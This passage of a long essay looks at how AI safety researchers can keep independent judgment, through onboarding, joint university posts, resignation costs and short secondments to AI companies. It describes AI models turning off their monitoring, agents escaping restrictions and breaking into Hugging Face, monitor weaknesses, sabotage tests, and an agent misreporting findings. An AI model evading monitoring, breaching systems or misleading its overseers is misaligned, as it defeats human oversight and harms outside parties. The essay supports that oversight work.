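| Extra hour about Wipro | 101 | 52 | 51% |
| Usual orientation only | 408 | 244 | 60% |

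The gap between the first and last rows is large, but the evidence for a difference between the two kinds of extra hour is weaker. Even if the two sessions had the same effect, chance would produce a difference that large about one time in eight. The difference became statistically significant only after Cable and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, work experience, location and the customer whose calls the newcomers answered.

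Cable and colleagues write that they assigned batches of newcomers to the three programmes, but don't say that they did so at random. In TED's *Starting a new job is stressful* (2018), an extract from his book, Cable says that they randomly assigned the new hires. Even if the assignment was random, they assigned whole batches rather than individuals. A group of 96 people contained only four to six batches, so one very good trainer could have affected a fifth of the group.

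The groups also differed before the experiment began. The correlations in the paper imply that the people who talked about themselves had an average of about 14 months of earlier work experience, compared with 5 months in the group that heard about Wipro and 2 months in the group with the usual orientation. People with more experience were less likely to leave, regardless of what their first day was like. The adjustment for experience corrects part of this problem, but it can't remove other differences that came with experience.

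The evidence on customer service is weaker. Wipro supplied customer ratings for only 97 people, all on one account. After adjustment, those who had talked about themselves scored 10.5 percentage points higher than those with the usual orientation, but not reliably higher than those who had heard about Wipro. Without adjustment, attending the hour about themselves had almost no correlation with the ratings (−.03). In the extract that TED published, Cable gives satisfaction as 72 per cent against 61. These figures may not be averages of what customers said, because they match the statistical model's baseline and that baseline minus 10.5 points, and the baseline describes an imaginary newcomer aged zero.

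### Where 32 per cent and "at least 60 per cent" come from

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Reinventing Employee Onboarding*, a version of the study for managers, reports that employees were "more than 32%" less likely to quit. This figure is the relative fall in the share who left, from 60 per cent to 41 per cent. The extract in TED mislabels it as a 32 per cent improvement in retention. The share who stayed rose by nearly half, from 40 per cent to 59 per cent.

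The figure of "at least 60 per cent" probably refers to odds, meaning the number who leave divided by the number who stay. In the adjusted analysis, the odds of leaving were 157 per cent higher with the usual orientation than with the hour in which newcomers talked about themselves, and 250 per cent higher with the hour about Wipro. Talking about themselves therefore cut the odds by 61 per cent compared with the usual orientation and by 71 per cent compared with the hour about Wipro. Odds exaggerate the change when leaving is this common. A reader who took 60 per cent as the fall in departures would expect about 24 in 100 of these newcomers to leave, but 41 did.

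Other accounts give different figures. Fierce Healthcare's *Employee-retention tip* gives "more than 20 percent", which fits the comparison with the group whose onboarding hour was about Wipro. *Learn from churn*, published by UNC Kenan-Flagler, the business school of one of the researchers, claims a 100 per cent reduction in turnover, which would mean that nobody left.

### The laboratory study and the doubts about it

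Cable and colleagues then ran a shorter version with 175 students at an American university, who joined a research team for a day and were paid to enter data and solve problems. They held nine sessions, three for each programme. Some students read about how the team would let them express themselves, answered the Wipro questions and designed a logo from their own names. Others read about the team's values and designed a logo for the team. The rest got a brief introduction and also made a team logo.

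The next day, 43 of the 58 students who had written about themselves came back for more paid work, compared with 32 of the 59 who had read about the team's values and 32 of the 58 who had been given the brief introduction. Those who had written about themselves also made more correct entries in half an hour (about 106, compared with 97 and 99) and were more satisfied. They agreed more strongly that they could be themselves in the job, and Cable and colleagues concluded that this feeling explained much of the effect.

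A finding of research misconduct against Francesca Gino is a serious reason not to rely on these results. *Final Report of Investigation Committee Concerning Allegations against Professor Francesca Gino* (Amabile, Kaplan and Cole, 2023), submitted to the dean of Harvard Business School in March 2023, concluded that she had committed misconduct in four other papers, all since retracted. Gino denies committing misconduct. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025.

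The Wipro paper was not one of the four. Many Co-Authors, a project that asked Gino's co-authors where their data came from, covers the paper's two studies in *Breaking Them In Or Eliciting Their Best* (2023). According to that entry, Staats led the collection and analysis of the Wipro data, and Gino had no part in collecting them. The entry also says that Gino led the laboratory study and that neither of her co-authors ever had its raw data. Many Co-Authors warns that it does not check the answers it reports.

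Cable added that he and his colleagues still have the Wipro data and have replicated the results, meaning that they reran the analysis on the same data. This can catch a calculation error but can't show that the effect would appear at another company. Outsiders can't repeat the check because a confidentiality agreement with Wipro prevents Cable and his colleagues from publishing the data.

The laboratory study was meant to replicate the Wipro experiment, but outsiders can no longer trust it. It also supplied the only direct evidence that self-expression was the reason people stayed. London Business School's *Alive at work!*, a submission about the influence of Cable's research, reports that Wipro adopted the practice in 2013 but cites no independent repetition of the experiment. The Wipro result is still worth taking seriously as a sign that one hour of onboarding can affect whether people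 stay, though it comes from a single unrepeated experiment with a few batches of newcomers.

### What staying in a call centre says about judging a model

Even if the result is right, it covers only whether newcomers stayed and whether callers liked them. The experiment did not record whether newcomers disagreed with a manager or were right when they did. Cable and colleagues expected that people who feel free to be themselves would also voice more of their own ideas, but they left both this and role innovation to future research.

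The life-raft puzzle came closest to testing judgment. Each newcomer chose a ranking before hearing anyone else's, then explained it to the group. The researchers used the puzzle only to get people thinking about themselves, but if they had collected the rankings before and after the discussion, they could have seen who gave up a good answer to match the others.

More worryingly, the hour may also make people more attached to the company. In the TED extract, a Wipro manager told Cable that being recognized as individuals helped newcomers "identify with the organizations much faster". MIT Sloan Management Review recommends the method to managers as a way to make staff more connected, more engaged and more likely to stay. A call centre only gains from this, but a safety researcher who feels that her company values her for who she is may find it harder to believe that the company is making a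 dangerous mistake, and harder to leave if it is.

The laboratory study did measure pressure to conform, though its data are weak evidence. On a scale from 1 to 7, students who had written about themselves rated the pressure at 2.94, compared with 2.86 after the brief introduction and 3.55 after reading about the team's values. Praising the team made people feel more pressure, but asking them about themselves did not reduce it below the level after the brief introduction.

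Hiring for shared values may weaken the effect further. Cable and colleagues expect the two kinds of session to have more similar results when newcomers already share the organization's values. If an AI company recruits people for their belief in its mission, a new safety researcher who is asked what she is like at her best might simply describe herself working on that mission.

Copying the hour-long Wipro session would probably make a safety researcher's first day more pleasant but do little for her independent judgment. She needs to hold on to particular beliefs about risk and notice when they change, not to protect her personality.

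### An equivalent for a safety researcher

An arrangement aimed at those beliefs could build on the dated forecasts she leaves with an outsider before her first day by adding a statement of what would make her object or leave. Carlsmith has published part of such a statement. In the debate over Elmore's call to quit, someone suggested that recruits publicly commit to yellow lines, at which they would seriously reconsider, and red lines, at which they would leave.

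Such a line has to be as specific as the forecasts. "I will resign if the company becomes reckless" doesn't specify an observable event that would trigger the resignation, and each small step towards recklessness can look reasonable at the time. If a researcher makes her promise public and good evidence later shows that her line was in the wrong place, she may defend it to avoid looking weak, which would be another failure of independent judgment. Sharing the line only with the outsider avoids most of that embarrassment and still prevents her from quietly rewriting it.

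The outside reader should know enough about AI to tell a good reason from a poor one, and should not work at the company, own its stock or hope to work there. If the researcher also holds a university post, a colleague there might do. On dates fixed in advance, the reader asks her the original questions again and shows her the old answers only after she has responded, so that she can't simply repeat them. If an answer has changed, the reader asks what evidence changed it. The advice from 80,000 Hours to keep friends outside the company is a looser version of this. No AI company seems to have publicly tried the full arrangement.

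Having researchers start separately is the easiest element to arrange, because companies often hire one person at a time, though seldom to protect anyone's judgment. It is also the element least certain to help. In the pooled studies of onboarding, group programmes were linked most clearly to acceptance by colleagues, so a researcher who starts alone may need other ways to get to know people. She should still get full technical training, as every newcomer at Wipro did.

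She also needs time to form a view before she hears the team's. When a test result comes in, she could read the raw records and write down her verdict before anyone tells her what it probably means. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts similarly give their estimates privately before they see one another's. This takes some of the company's time, and it protects only her first opinion, since she may still abandon a correct verdict in the meeting an hour later.

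These measures mainly counter the influence of shared assumptions. They also slightly counter the pull of friendship, because she would not want to disappoint the reader either. They don't remove the financial pressure on her or give her information that the company withholds.

### An illustration over twelve months

The following example is invented. Suppose the researcher whose model turned off its recording in 4 of 100 runs had joined under this arrangement.

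A month before starting, she estimates a 30 per cent chance that a model of this type will evade its monitoring in real use. She writes that she will recommend a delay if a model turns off its monitoring in more than 1 run in 100 and nobody has shown why, and that she will resign if the company hides such a result from the people who decide on the release. Her reader is a university scientist who tests similar models. Her contract lets her tell the reader her estimates and whether a model has crossed one of her thresholds, but not show the reader any company files.

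She starts alone, and an engineer teaches her the tools. In her first month she reads the records of three old tests without the team's conclusions and writes a verdict on each. She agrees with the team on two. On the third she recommends a delay because of a problem that turns out to be a fault in the recording software, which the team had found in an afternoon. Her independent view was wrong, but she learned something about the software that she would otherwise have taken on trust.

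In month three, nine days before the release, the model turns off the recording in 4 runs in 100. She writes "delay" before the meeting at which the engineers blame the clumsy instruction. They rewrite it and run the test 200 more times before the release date, and the model turns off the recording once. Her manager points out that this is half her limit of 1 run in 100. But a model that did it at exactly that limit would produce at most one case in 200 runs about 40 per cent of the time, so she asks for the rest of the three weeks and gets it. After 600 runs there is still only one case. A model at her limit would do that well about 2 per cent of the time, so she withdraws her objection. The engineers were right about the instruction, and the extra testing delayed the release by twelve days.

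In month six, the reader repeats the questions. She now puts the chance of evasion at 15 per cent and says she would recommend a delay at 5 runs in 100. Then they open the old copy. She can explain the drop from 30 to 15 per cent by what she has learned from the tests, but her only explanation for moving her limit from 1 run to 5 is that her team uses 5. After a week's thought she sets the limit at 2, because the recording software fails on its own about once in 100 runs, and she writes that reason down.

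In month ten, another model turns off its recording in 3 runs out of 100. Nobody finds the cause, and the company releases the model. In month twelve she gives the reader the same answers as in month six, 15 per cent and a limit of 2 in 100. The reader asks whether a model has crossed that limit. She says yes, and that she signed the release form with "no objection" because the team had already waited for her once. Her judgment has not changed over the year, but she did not use it when the company was deciding. The reader can tell her so, but cannot reopen the decision or protect her job if she tries to reopen it.

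## Joint appointments at a university and an AI company

In a joint appointment, a person holds both a university post and a company post, so a safety researcher who falls out with her company still has a job at the university. Computer scientists argued about such appointments in 2018, when Facebook was using them to staff its AI laboratories. They worried mostly about teaching and the loss of professors, but some of their arguments also apply to independent judgment.

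### The dispute over Facebook's scheme

In July 2018, Facebook (2018) announced a group of AI hires, several of whom would keep their university posts. Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, wrote the announcement and also had a "dual affiliation" with New York University. He told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2018) that these researchers usually spent 20, 50 or 80 per cent of their time at the company.

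Facebook said it was giving millions of dollars to the schools it hired from, but did not say what it would pay the two Carnegie Mellon professors who were to head its new Pittsburgh laboratory. It also paid for some of its researchers' campus projects so that they would spend less time writing grant applications. According to LeCun, intellectual property caused little trouble. The company published its research openly and seldom sought patents on it, and universities could do more or less what they liked with work that involved both them and the company.

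Companies had already hired many academics outright. Uber took 40 researchers from one Carnegie Mellon robotics centre in 2015. LeCun said Facebook's scheme was different because its professors kept teaching and advising students, as many professors of medicine, law and business do alongside their outside work. He told GeekWire that the company took only one or two people from each school. Facebook also opened laboratories close to universities because, as he told Fortune (2018), not everyone wanted to move near an existing one.

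Three computer science professors, Ben Recht, David Forsyth and Alexei Efros, replied in *You Cannot Serve Two Masters* (2018). They objected mainly to arrangements in which a professor gives the company 80 per cent of the week and the university 20. They didn't believe people could divide their attention like that. They argued that doctoral students would see too little of their advisers, and full-time colleagues would have to take over the absent professors' teaching and committee work. The title also refers to a conflict of loyalty, since a company and a university want different things from the same person.

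Recht and Efros worked at Berkeley. One of Facebook's new hires was keeping a part-time post there to advise students, and Facebook was also funding the university's AI laboratory. A professor in that laboratory who had never joined the scheme could therefore have a reason not to annoy Facebook.

Neither side had data on whether dual affiliation changed what professors concluded. LeCun's comparison with medicine also supports the other side, because medicine has found many problems where professors test products for the companies that sell them. His strongest argument was that if a company publishes nearly everything, a professor's outside peers can check her work whoever pays her. But he was describing a laboratory that, as he told the Post-Gazette, made scientific processes and no actual products. A safety researcher who tests an unreleased model is working on the product itself, and her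 peers may never see the results.

### Working for both, taking leave, or joining the board

Harvard created the Catalyst Professorship in 2024. Harvard Gazette's *Catalyst Professorship fosters collaboration with the private sector* (2026) describes it as a part-time role for distinguished senior faculty who also want to work in industry. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, took one in autumn 2025 while working on safety and alignment at OpenAI. In autumn 2026 he is running a Harvard course on AI safety. The guest lecturers listed on his blog (Barak, 2026) include Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones, university economists who study AI.

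The course gives Barak a regular audience that doesn't depend on OpenAI for a salary, which most safety researchers don't have. Outsiders can't easily judge how much more the arrangement protects him, because Harvard didn't specify in its announcement how his time and pay are divided or whether OpenAI reviews what he publishes.

Outside peers can check an AI company's claims, as Michael Brenner did. Brenner is an applied mathematician at Harvard who also works at Google. When OpenAI announced an AI-generated result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, he put aside his other work and spent five days checking it. In Harvard Gazette's *I don’t know if this is going to turn out well* (2026), he says that there has clearly been progress but that he is not quite convinced the result is correct. He thinks universities matter more than before because somebody has to decide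 what is true.

But Brenner was checking the work of one of Google's competitors. Barak did something similar in July 2025, when he publicly called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible and acknowledged that he worked for a rival. Both men were probably sincere, but a better test of independent judgment would be for each man to give an equally blunt verdict on a result from his own company a few days before a release.

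A professor who takes leave, by contrast, works full-time at the company and has a right to return to the university. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, spent an extended sabbatical at Anthropic, where he led a team that tested whether models could sabotage the people overseeing them. After returning he co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that people could lose control of their societies bit by bit even if no AI system seized power. That conclusion is uncomfortable for any AI company, so his time at Anthropic doesn't seem to have made him more cautious in public. Without a record of his earlier views, nobody can tell whether it changed his mind about anything else.

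A researcher on leave from a university spends every working day with her company colleagues, so the leave does little to protect her from adopting their assumptions. The right to return also doesn't protect someone who no longer wants to go back. In May 2018 Manuela Veloso, who headed Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department, took leave to run AI research at the bank J.P. Morgan Chase, and she was still running it years later. Other researchers give up their university posts entirely. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in mathematics in July 2026, is leaving the University of Toronto to work on AI safety at OpenAI, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*. He could presumably get another professorship whenever he wanted one, but most researchers couldn't.

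A board seat gives a professor authority over the company without making him an employee. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon, joined OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee in August 2024. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon’s Kolter Joins OpenAI Board of Directors, Safety and Security Committee* then described the committee as making recommendations. By November 2025 he was leading it, and Fortune (2025) reported that its four members could halt the release of a system they found unsafe. No employee in a joint appointment has that power. But a director sees less of the daily work than a researcher does, and has to rely on the company to tell him about worrying results.

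Kolter had not commented publicly by September 2026 on that summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions and got into outside computer systems, according to Сизов (2026), *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch. He still chaired the committee at the time. This is weak evidence about his judgment, because directors usually have to keep board business confidential and he may have objected strongly in private. His silence does show that a secure job elsewhere is not enough to make a person's views visible to outsiders.

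The same month, Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training language models from human feedback, joined the committee and was much more outspoken. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also asked the rest of the world to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. This advice also makes sense for directors and professors. The title "professor" doesn't fully describe Kolter's interests, because he lists two further outside posts, as co-founder and chief technical adviser of the AI security company Gray Swan AI and as chief expert at Bosch.

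### What a professorship does and doesn't protect

The most obvious protection is a university salary, but it may be only a partial one. The University of Washington's *CSE Faculty Arrivals Departures* records that the university reduced one professor's post to 50 per cent because of his long-term work for Amazon and the self-driving car company Cruise. If he left industry, he would have half a salary to fall back on unless the university restored the rest.

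Tenure makes it very hard for a university to dismiss a professor for what she says, but it doesn't stop an AI company that dislikes her conclusions from ending her company post. She would keep her professorship but lose access to the company's unreleased models, which gave her opinion much of its value. Tenure also goes to people who are already well established. Harvard's Catalyst posts are for senior faculty, so they can't help a researcher who has just finished a doctorate and is running the tests.

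Outside peers and the habit of publishing probably do more to protect a researcher's judgment than the salary does. If she spends two days a week among people who are alarmed by a problem that appears in 4 runs out of 100, she will at least remember that others find it alarming. They also expect her to publish, and may ask why she has stopped. Her confidentiality agreement limits how much they can help, because she can describe a problem to them only in general terms and they can't examine the evidence themselves.

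A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that publication review can also put researchers off a project. A professor could take such a project back to her university, as long as it didn't need the company's models or data. Some people negotiate more freedom. Dean Ball, a policy writer who joined OpenAI in July 2026, kept a fellowship at a think tank. He wrote in *That Untravell'd World*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that nobody at OpenAI would approve or edit the newsletter. An agreement like his or Carlsmith's protects a person's general opinions well, but it is less useful to someone whose most important knowledge is a test result that belongs to the company.

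Researchers who also hold a university post face a further difficulty, because their students can come to depend on the company. In its 2018 announcement, Facebook promised students the computing resources for large-scale research and said that some would work on topics of interest to its laboratory. In Paris, the number of doctoral students it supported under a French scheme rose from 15 to 40. This dependence has probably grown since, because, according to Brenner, even Harvard cannot afford the data centre needed to build large language models.

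Suppose a professor has four doctoral students whose experiments run on her company's machines. If she objects to a release and the company ends the collaboration, she keeps her tenure, but her students may lose two years of work. She might stay quiet for their sake, and would find this easier to justify to herself than staying quiet for money. A university could reduce this pressure by getting the company to commit to providing computing for the full length of each student's degree, whatever happens to the professor's post at the company.

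### Whether industry money shifts conclusions

Scholars have counted the financial ties between AI companies and universities, but have not shown whether those ties affect researchers' conclusions. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) looked up the funding of AI faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for *The Grey Hoodie Project*. More than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. They compare this funding with the tobacco industry's support for friendly scientists, but they didn't test whether professors with company money reached different conclusions from those without it, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

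Medicine has much better evidence. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, pooled 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by who paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach an overall conclusion in its favour.

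The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often. The bias therefore seems to enter through decisions that the usual checks miss, such as choosing a weak treatment for comparison, deciding whether to publish, or interpreting a mediocre result generously. A safety researcher makes the same kinds of decisions when she chooses which test to run and whether to report a result seen in 4 of 100 runs in a paragraph or a footnote.

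The Cochrane review compares sponsors, whereas a joint appointment ties a company to a person. *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* (Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues, 2017) offers a closer comparison, covering 195 drug trials published in 2013. Of the 132 trials whose lead investigators had financial ties to drug companies, 103 (78 per cent) had a positive result, compared with 33 of the 63 trials (52 per cent) whose lead investigators had no such ties. The association remained after adjustment for who had funded the trial. Many investigators of this kind work at universities and teaching hospitals, so an academic post evidently doesn't remove the association.

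None of this proves that money changed anyone's mind, because companies may seek out scientists who already believe in a drug or fund the drugs most likely to work. AI companies may likewise hire professors who already agree with them. The analogy between drug trials and AI safety research is also imperfect. A drug trial is normally judged by a measure chosen in advance, while safety testers often have to decide afterwards what an odd result means, which leaves more room for bias. On the other hand, companies hire safety researchers partly to find faults, and good researchers gain a reputation by finding them.

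The most important difference is that medical researchers could compare sponsored trials with independent ones, whereas an unreleased AI model may have no independent tests. A bias of the same size would therefore be much harder to detect.

### What resigning would cost

A professorship should make it cheaper to resign, but how much cheaper depends on the rest of the researcher's pay. Suppose she has worked full-time at an AI company for two years, with or without a university post to return to. All the figures here are invented, and they ignore tax:

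- The company pays her $400,000 a year.
- If she has stock, she received $1.6 million of it when she joined, and it vests evenly over four years. Half has vested, $800,000 has not, and the price stays the same.
- The university would pay her $180,000 a year, starting at once.
- Without a university post, she would spend nine months looking for work and then earn $180,000 a year.

The table covers the two years after she resigns. All her stock would have vested by the end of that period. "No unvested stock" means either the company never gave her any stock or she already owns all of it.

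| Her position | Income if she stays | Income if she resigns | Cost of resigning |
|---|---|---|---|
| University post, no unvested stock | $800,000 | $360,000 | $440,000 |
| No post, no unvested stock | $800,000 | $225,000 | $575,000 |
| University post, unvested stock | $1,600,000 | $360,000 | $1,240,000 |
| No post, unvested stock | $1,600,000 | $225,000 | $1,375,000 |

The university post saves her $135,000, or nine months' pay, whether or not she has unvested stock. That is 23 per cent of the cost of resigning if she has none, and 10 per cent if she has some. If the stock tripled in value, the post would cover less than 5 per cent. At a fast-growing company, the same professorship could therefore matter less and less to her decision.

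These totals understate the post's value in two ways. A researcher with rent to pay and few savings may fear nine months without a salary more than losing $800,000 she has never had. Her job search could also take longer, particularly if other AI companies regard her as a troublemaker. If she found no work for two years, the post would be worth $360,000.

A half-time joint appointment changes the figures more. Suppose the university pays the researcher $90,000 a year and the company gives her half the salary and half the stock. She would earn $980,000 by staying in both posts for two years. If she left the company and the university took her back full-time, she would earn $360,000, so resigning would cost her $620,000, half of what it costs the full-time researcher with a post and unvested stock. If the university kept her at half-time, resigning would cost her $800,000. Resigning costs her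 less than it costs the full-time researcher mainly because she would earn less at the company to begin with, which few people would see as a benefit when negotiating the job.

If the company replaced her stock with the same amount of cash, she would still give up $400,000 a year on top of her salary by resigning. The change would help her if she objected to a release and stayed. If she has sold none of her stock, she holds $1.6 million of it, including unvested shares. Should her objection delay a major release and the share price fall by 5 per cent, she would lose $80,000. A professorship would not protect her against that loss, because she would still be at the company.

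## Short placements of outside researchers inside AI companies

Unlike a professor with a joint appointment, who still works for the AI company, a researcher on secondment is employed only by her home organization. That organization lends her to the company, called the host, for a limited time. Suppose a non-profit had lent out the researcher whose model turned off its recording in 4 of 100 runs. The company could have sent her home for recommending a delay, but it couldn't have cut her salary, and she would have had no company stock to lose.

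Three placements in 2026 came close to this. In one, a METR researcher worked at Anthropic. In the other two, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, worked at OpenAI. None lasted longer than about a month. Three cases are too few to show whether secondment protects judgment, but METR has been unusually open about the terms and the pressure it felt.

### Who employs, pays and supervises

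The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 is a useful model for these placements because the parties must agree on terms in advance. Federal agencies use it to borrow staff from universities, state and local governments and some non-profits, and to lend out their own. The agency, the home organization and the person on loan sign a written agreement covering duties, dates and costs. An assignment can last up to two years, and the parties can extend it by up to two more.

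When a professor goes to a federal agency on "detail", the form of assignment closest to a secondment, her university still employs her and pays her salary. The agency may reimburse the university for all, some or none of the cost. The agreement can name her supervisor, and in practice an agency manager usually directs her daily work. She returns to her university post when the assignment ends. A federal employee who goes to a university must agree to work for the government afterwards for as long as the assignment lasted, or repay its costs other than salary.

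Any reimbursement goes to the university, so a quarrel with the agency doesn't stop the professor's pay. But the quarrel could cost the university money, so a home organization that relies on such payments has its own reason to keep the host happy.

A federal conflict-of-interest law also applies to the professor while she is on detail. It generally bars her from working on government matters that affect the finances of her university or of any organization she is negotiating with for a job.

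These rules protect a public body from a visitor's outside loyalties. Britain made a similar arrangement in 2023, when Yarin Gal, an Oxford computer scientist, kept his university post while serving as research director of what is now the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. At an AI company, by contrast, the host might bias the visitor's judgment, and her loyalty to her home organization is the safeguard. So the home organization, not the host, should supervise her conclusions, and the rule about job negotiations should apply to jobs with the host.

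### The three placements compared

David Rein of METR tested the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. METR (2026) says he stayed for three weeks, though some accounts say a month. An Anthropic employee proposed the exercise, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In the summer, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood did similar work at OpenAI, in what the organizations called a pilot.

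The third placement was an investigation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to analyse what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in detail. The main source for the terms of the pilot is The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

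| | Rein at Anthropic | Monitoring pilot at OpenAI | Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors | One from METR | One from METR, one from Redwood | Two from METR, and one from Redwood on contract to METR |
| Time | Three weeks, early in the year | 21 July to 11 August | Six days in three visits, 29 July to 16 August |
| Access | "Substantial" access to relevant systems and information; staff answered questions | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | About 1,300 agent transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages; talks with nine researchers; no direct access to OpenAI's data systems |
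| Escorts and devices | METR's announcement gives no details | OpenAI staff accompanied the visitors, whose OpenAI devices never left the premises | The visitors worked on OpenAI's premises |
| Payment | METR's announcement gives no details | The Straits Times gives no details | No fee, but about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models |
| Report | 26 pages for Anthropic; some METR staff saw a redacted copy; METR published findings in May | 61 pages for OpenAI; a broad summary for the public | A private report for OpenAI; a long public report |
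| Redaction | Anthropic could remove or anonymize non-public information | OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the visitors could not independently disclose that it had | OpenAI could remove non-public information, and the visitors could say whether anything important was missing |

METR's standard policy is to take no payment from a company for an independent assessment, and this presumably applies to the monitoring placements too. OpenAI employees escorted the evaluators during the pilot, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. The precautions were taken because AI companies worry that visiting evaluators could carry secrets to rivals.

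In both monitoring placements, outside researchers found weaknesses that the host had not known about, and both hosts say they have fixed at least some of them. Outsiders can evidently do useful work in three weeks. But neither placement was a hard test of independent judgment, because a company generally wants to know where its monitoring fails. Neither required the visitor to tell the host something unwelcome, such as that it should hold back a profitable model.

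Rein's placement also limited the role of his home organization, METR. His colleagues there could read at most a redacted version of what he wrote for Anthropic. If an Anthropic engineer had talked him out of a sound conclusion, nobody at METR could have checked the change against the full report. Secrecy rules like these may be unavoidable, but they leave a researcher with much less support from his home organization.

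Publication terms did not improve steadily over the year. In May, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report*, which included Rein's findings, without giving any company the right to approve the report as a whole. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR (2026) published about the model GPT-5.6 Sol. The Hugging Face report carries a statement at the front that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. The summary of the monitoring pilot, published in October, could not include such a statement. The visitors in that pilot had seen OpenAI's internal code, and they may have had to accept a less open report in exchange for this deeper access. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future evaluations.

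### What a short stay buys

A three-week visitor leaves long before the three-month peak in job satisfaction that Boswell and colleagues found. She doesn't attend an induction course or work towards a promotion, and she probably won't owe anyone there a favour as large as finding her a flat. Afterwards she returns to colleagues who will ask what she saw. A researcher in a four-month placement, such as the one Apollo Research agreed with OpenAI in November 2026, would still be at the company when satisfaction peaks.

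A researcher visiting for three weeks may hear several times that the company must not fall behind its rivals, but she doesn't have to organize her working life around that idea. In March's terms, she leaves before the organizational code has had many chances to change her beliefs. Some regulators replace their inspectors after a fixed term for the same reason, though those terms last years rather than weeks.

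How much a short placement helps depends on what the researcher believed when she arrived. Some METR researchers came from AI companies, and someone who absorbed the industry's outlook over five years will still have it after a three-week placement. No one seems to have recorded the visitors' estimates of risk before and after any of the three placements, although it would have taken each visitor an hour.

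### What a short stay costs

A visitor also needs time to learn how things work. Like the researcher in the twelve-month illustration, a three-week visitor might mistake a fault in the recording software for a dangerous result, but she might leave before anyone corrected her. Or an engineer might tell her on the second day that the software is unreliable, and she would have to decide whether to take his word for it.

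In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, one word kept appearing in the agents' messages, and Wijk and colleagues took it for the name of a phase in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent. OpenAI had originally planned a single two-day visit, and if the work had stopped after that visit, the mistake would probably have gone into the published report.

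The short stay also made them depend on OpenAI's choice of evidence. For the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. An agent that had used the message board without leaving such signs could easily have been missing. After Wijk and colleagues pointed out in a draft that their data were incomplete, OpenAI, to its credit, invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. Still, the visitors spent four of their six days with roughly a fifth of the transcripts they eventually used.

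To check the larger set, they drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. If OpenAI had left out a group of active agents, some messages would have had no author in the set. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. The messages came from OpenAI too, so the check couldn't rule out gaps in both sets of data. The check is still much better than trusting the host, and any visitor who gets two overlapping sets of records could do the same.

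Apart from the time limits, the agreement restricted the investigation to seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. These excluded questions are at least as important as the seven for judging how dangerous OpenAI's systems are.

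Another difficulty is that the escort who keeps the visitor away from trade secrets often also explains what she is looking at. If the escort sits in on her conversations, an employee who thinks the company has missed something has to say so in front of a colleague. The visitor's home organization could ask for private interviews, after which the company could check her notes for secrets but not learn who told her what.

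### When AI agents do the reading

Wijk and colleagues gave much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents read the transcripts, looked for patterns and picked out passages for the three humans to inspect, producing well over a thousand pages. The humans checked what they could, but they took some time to notice that one early chart omitted a large amount of data. An agent also reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. In an August post that Mother Jones quotes, Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

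The visitors had to rely on the model so heavily partly because OpenAI gave them only six days, which a commenter in the LessWrong thread *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* gave as the reason. But they couldn't have read all 1,300 transcripts in a placement of any reasonable length. AI developers measure text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 50 hours to read a transcript of one million tokens, and many of these were several times longer. Even if each had been only one million tokens long, three people reading forty hours a week would have needed more than ten years. Three more weeks would still have let the visitors check far more of the agents' claims.

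The choice of GPT-5.6 Sol to summarise transcripts is harder to defend, because OpenAI made it and it was the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that its summaries often took the agent's viewpoint uncritically, and they worried that this made their picture of the agents too charitable. They also couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately misled them, though they saw no specific case of this.

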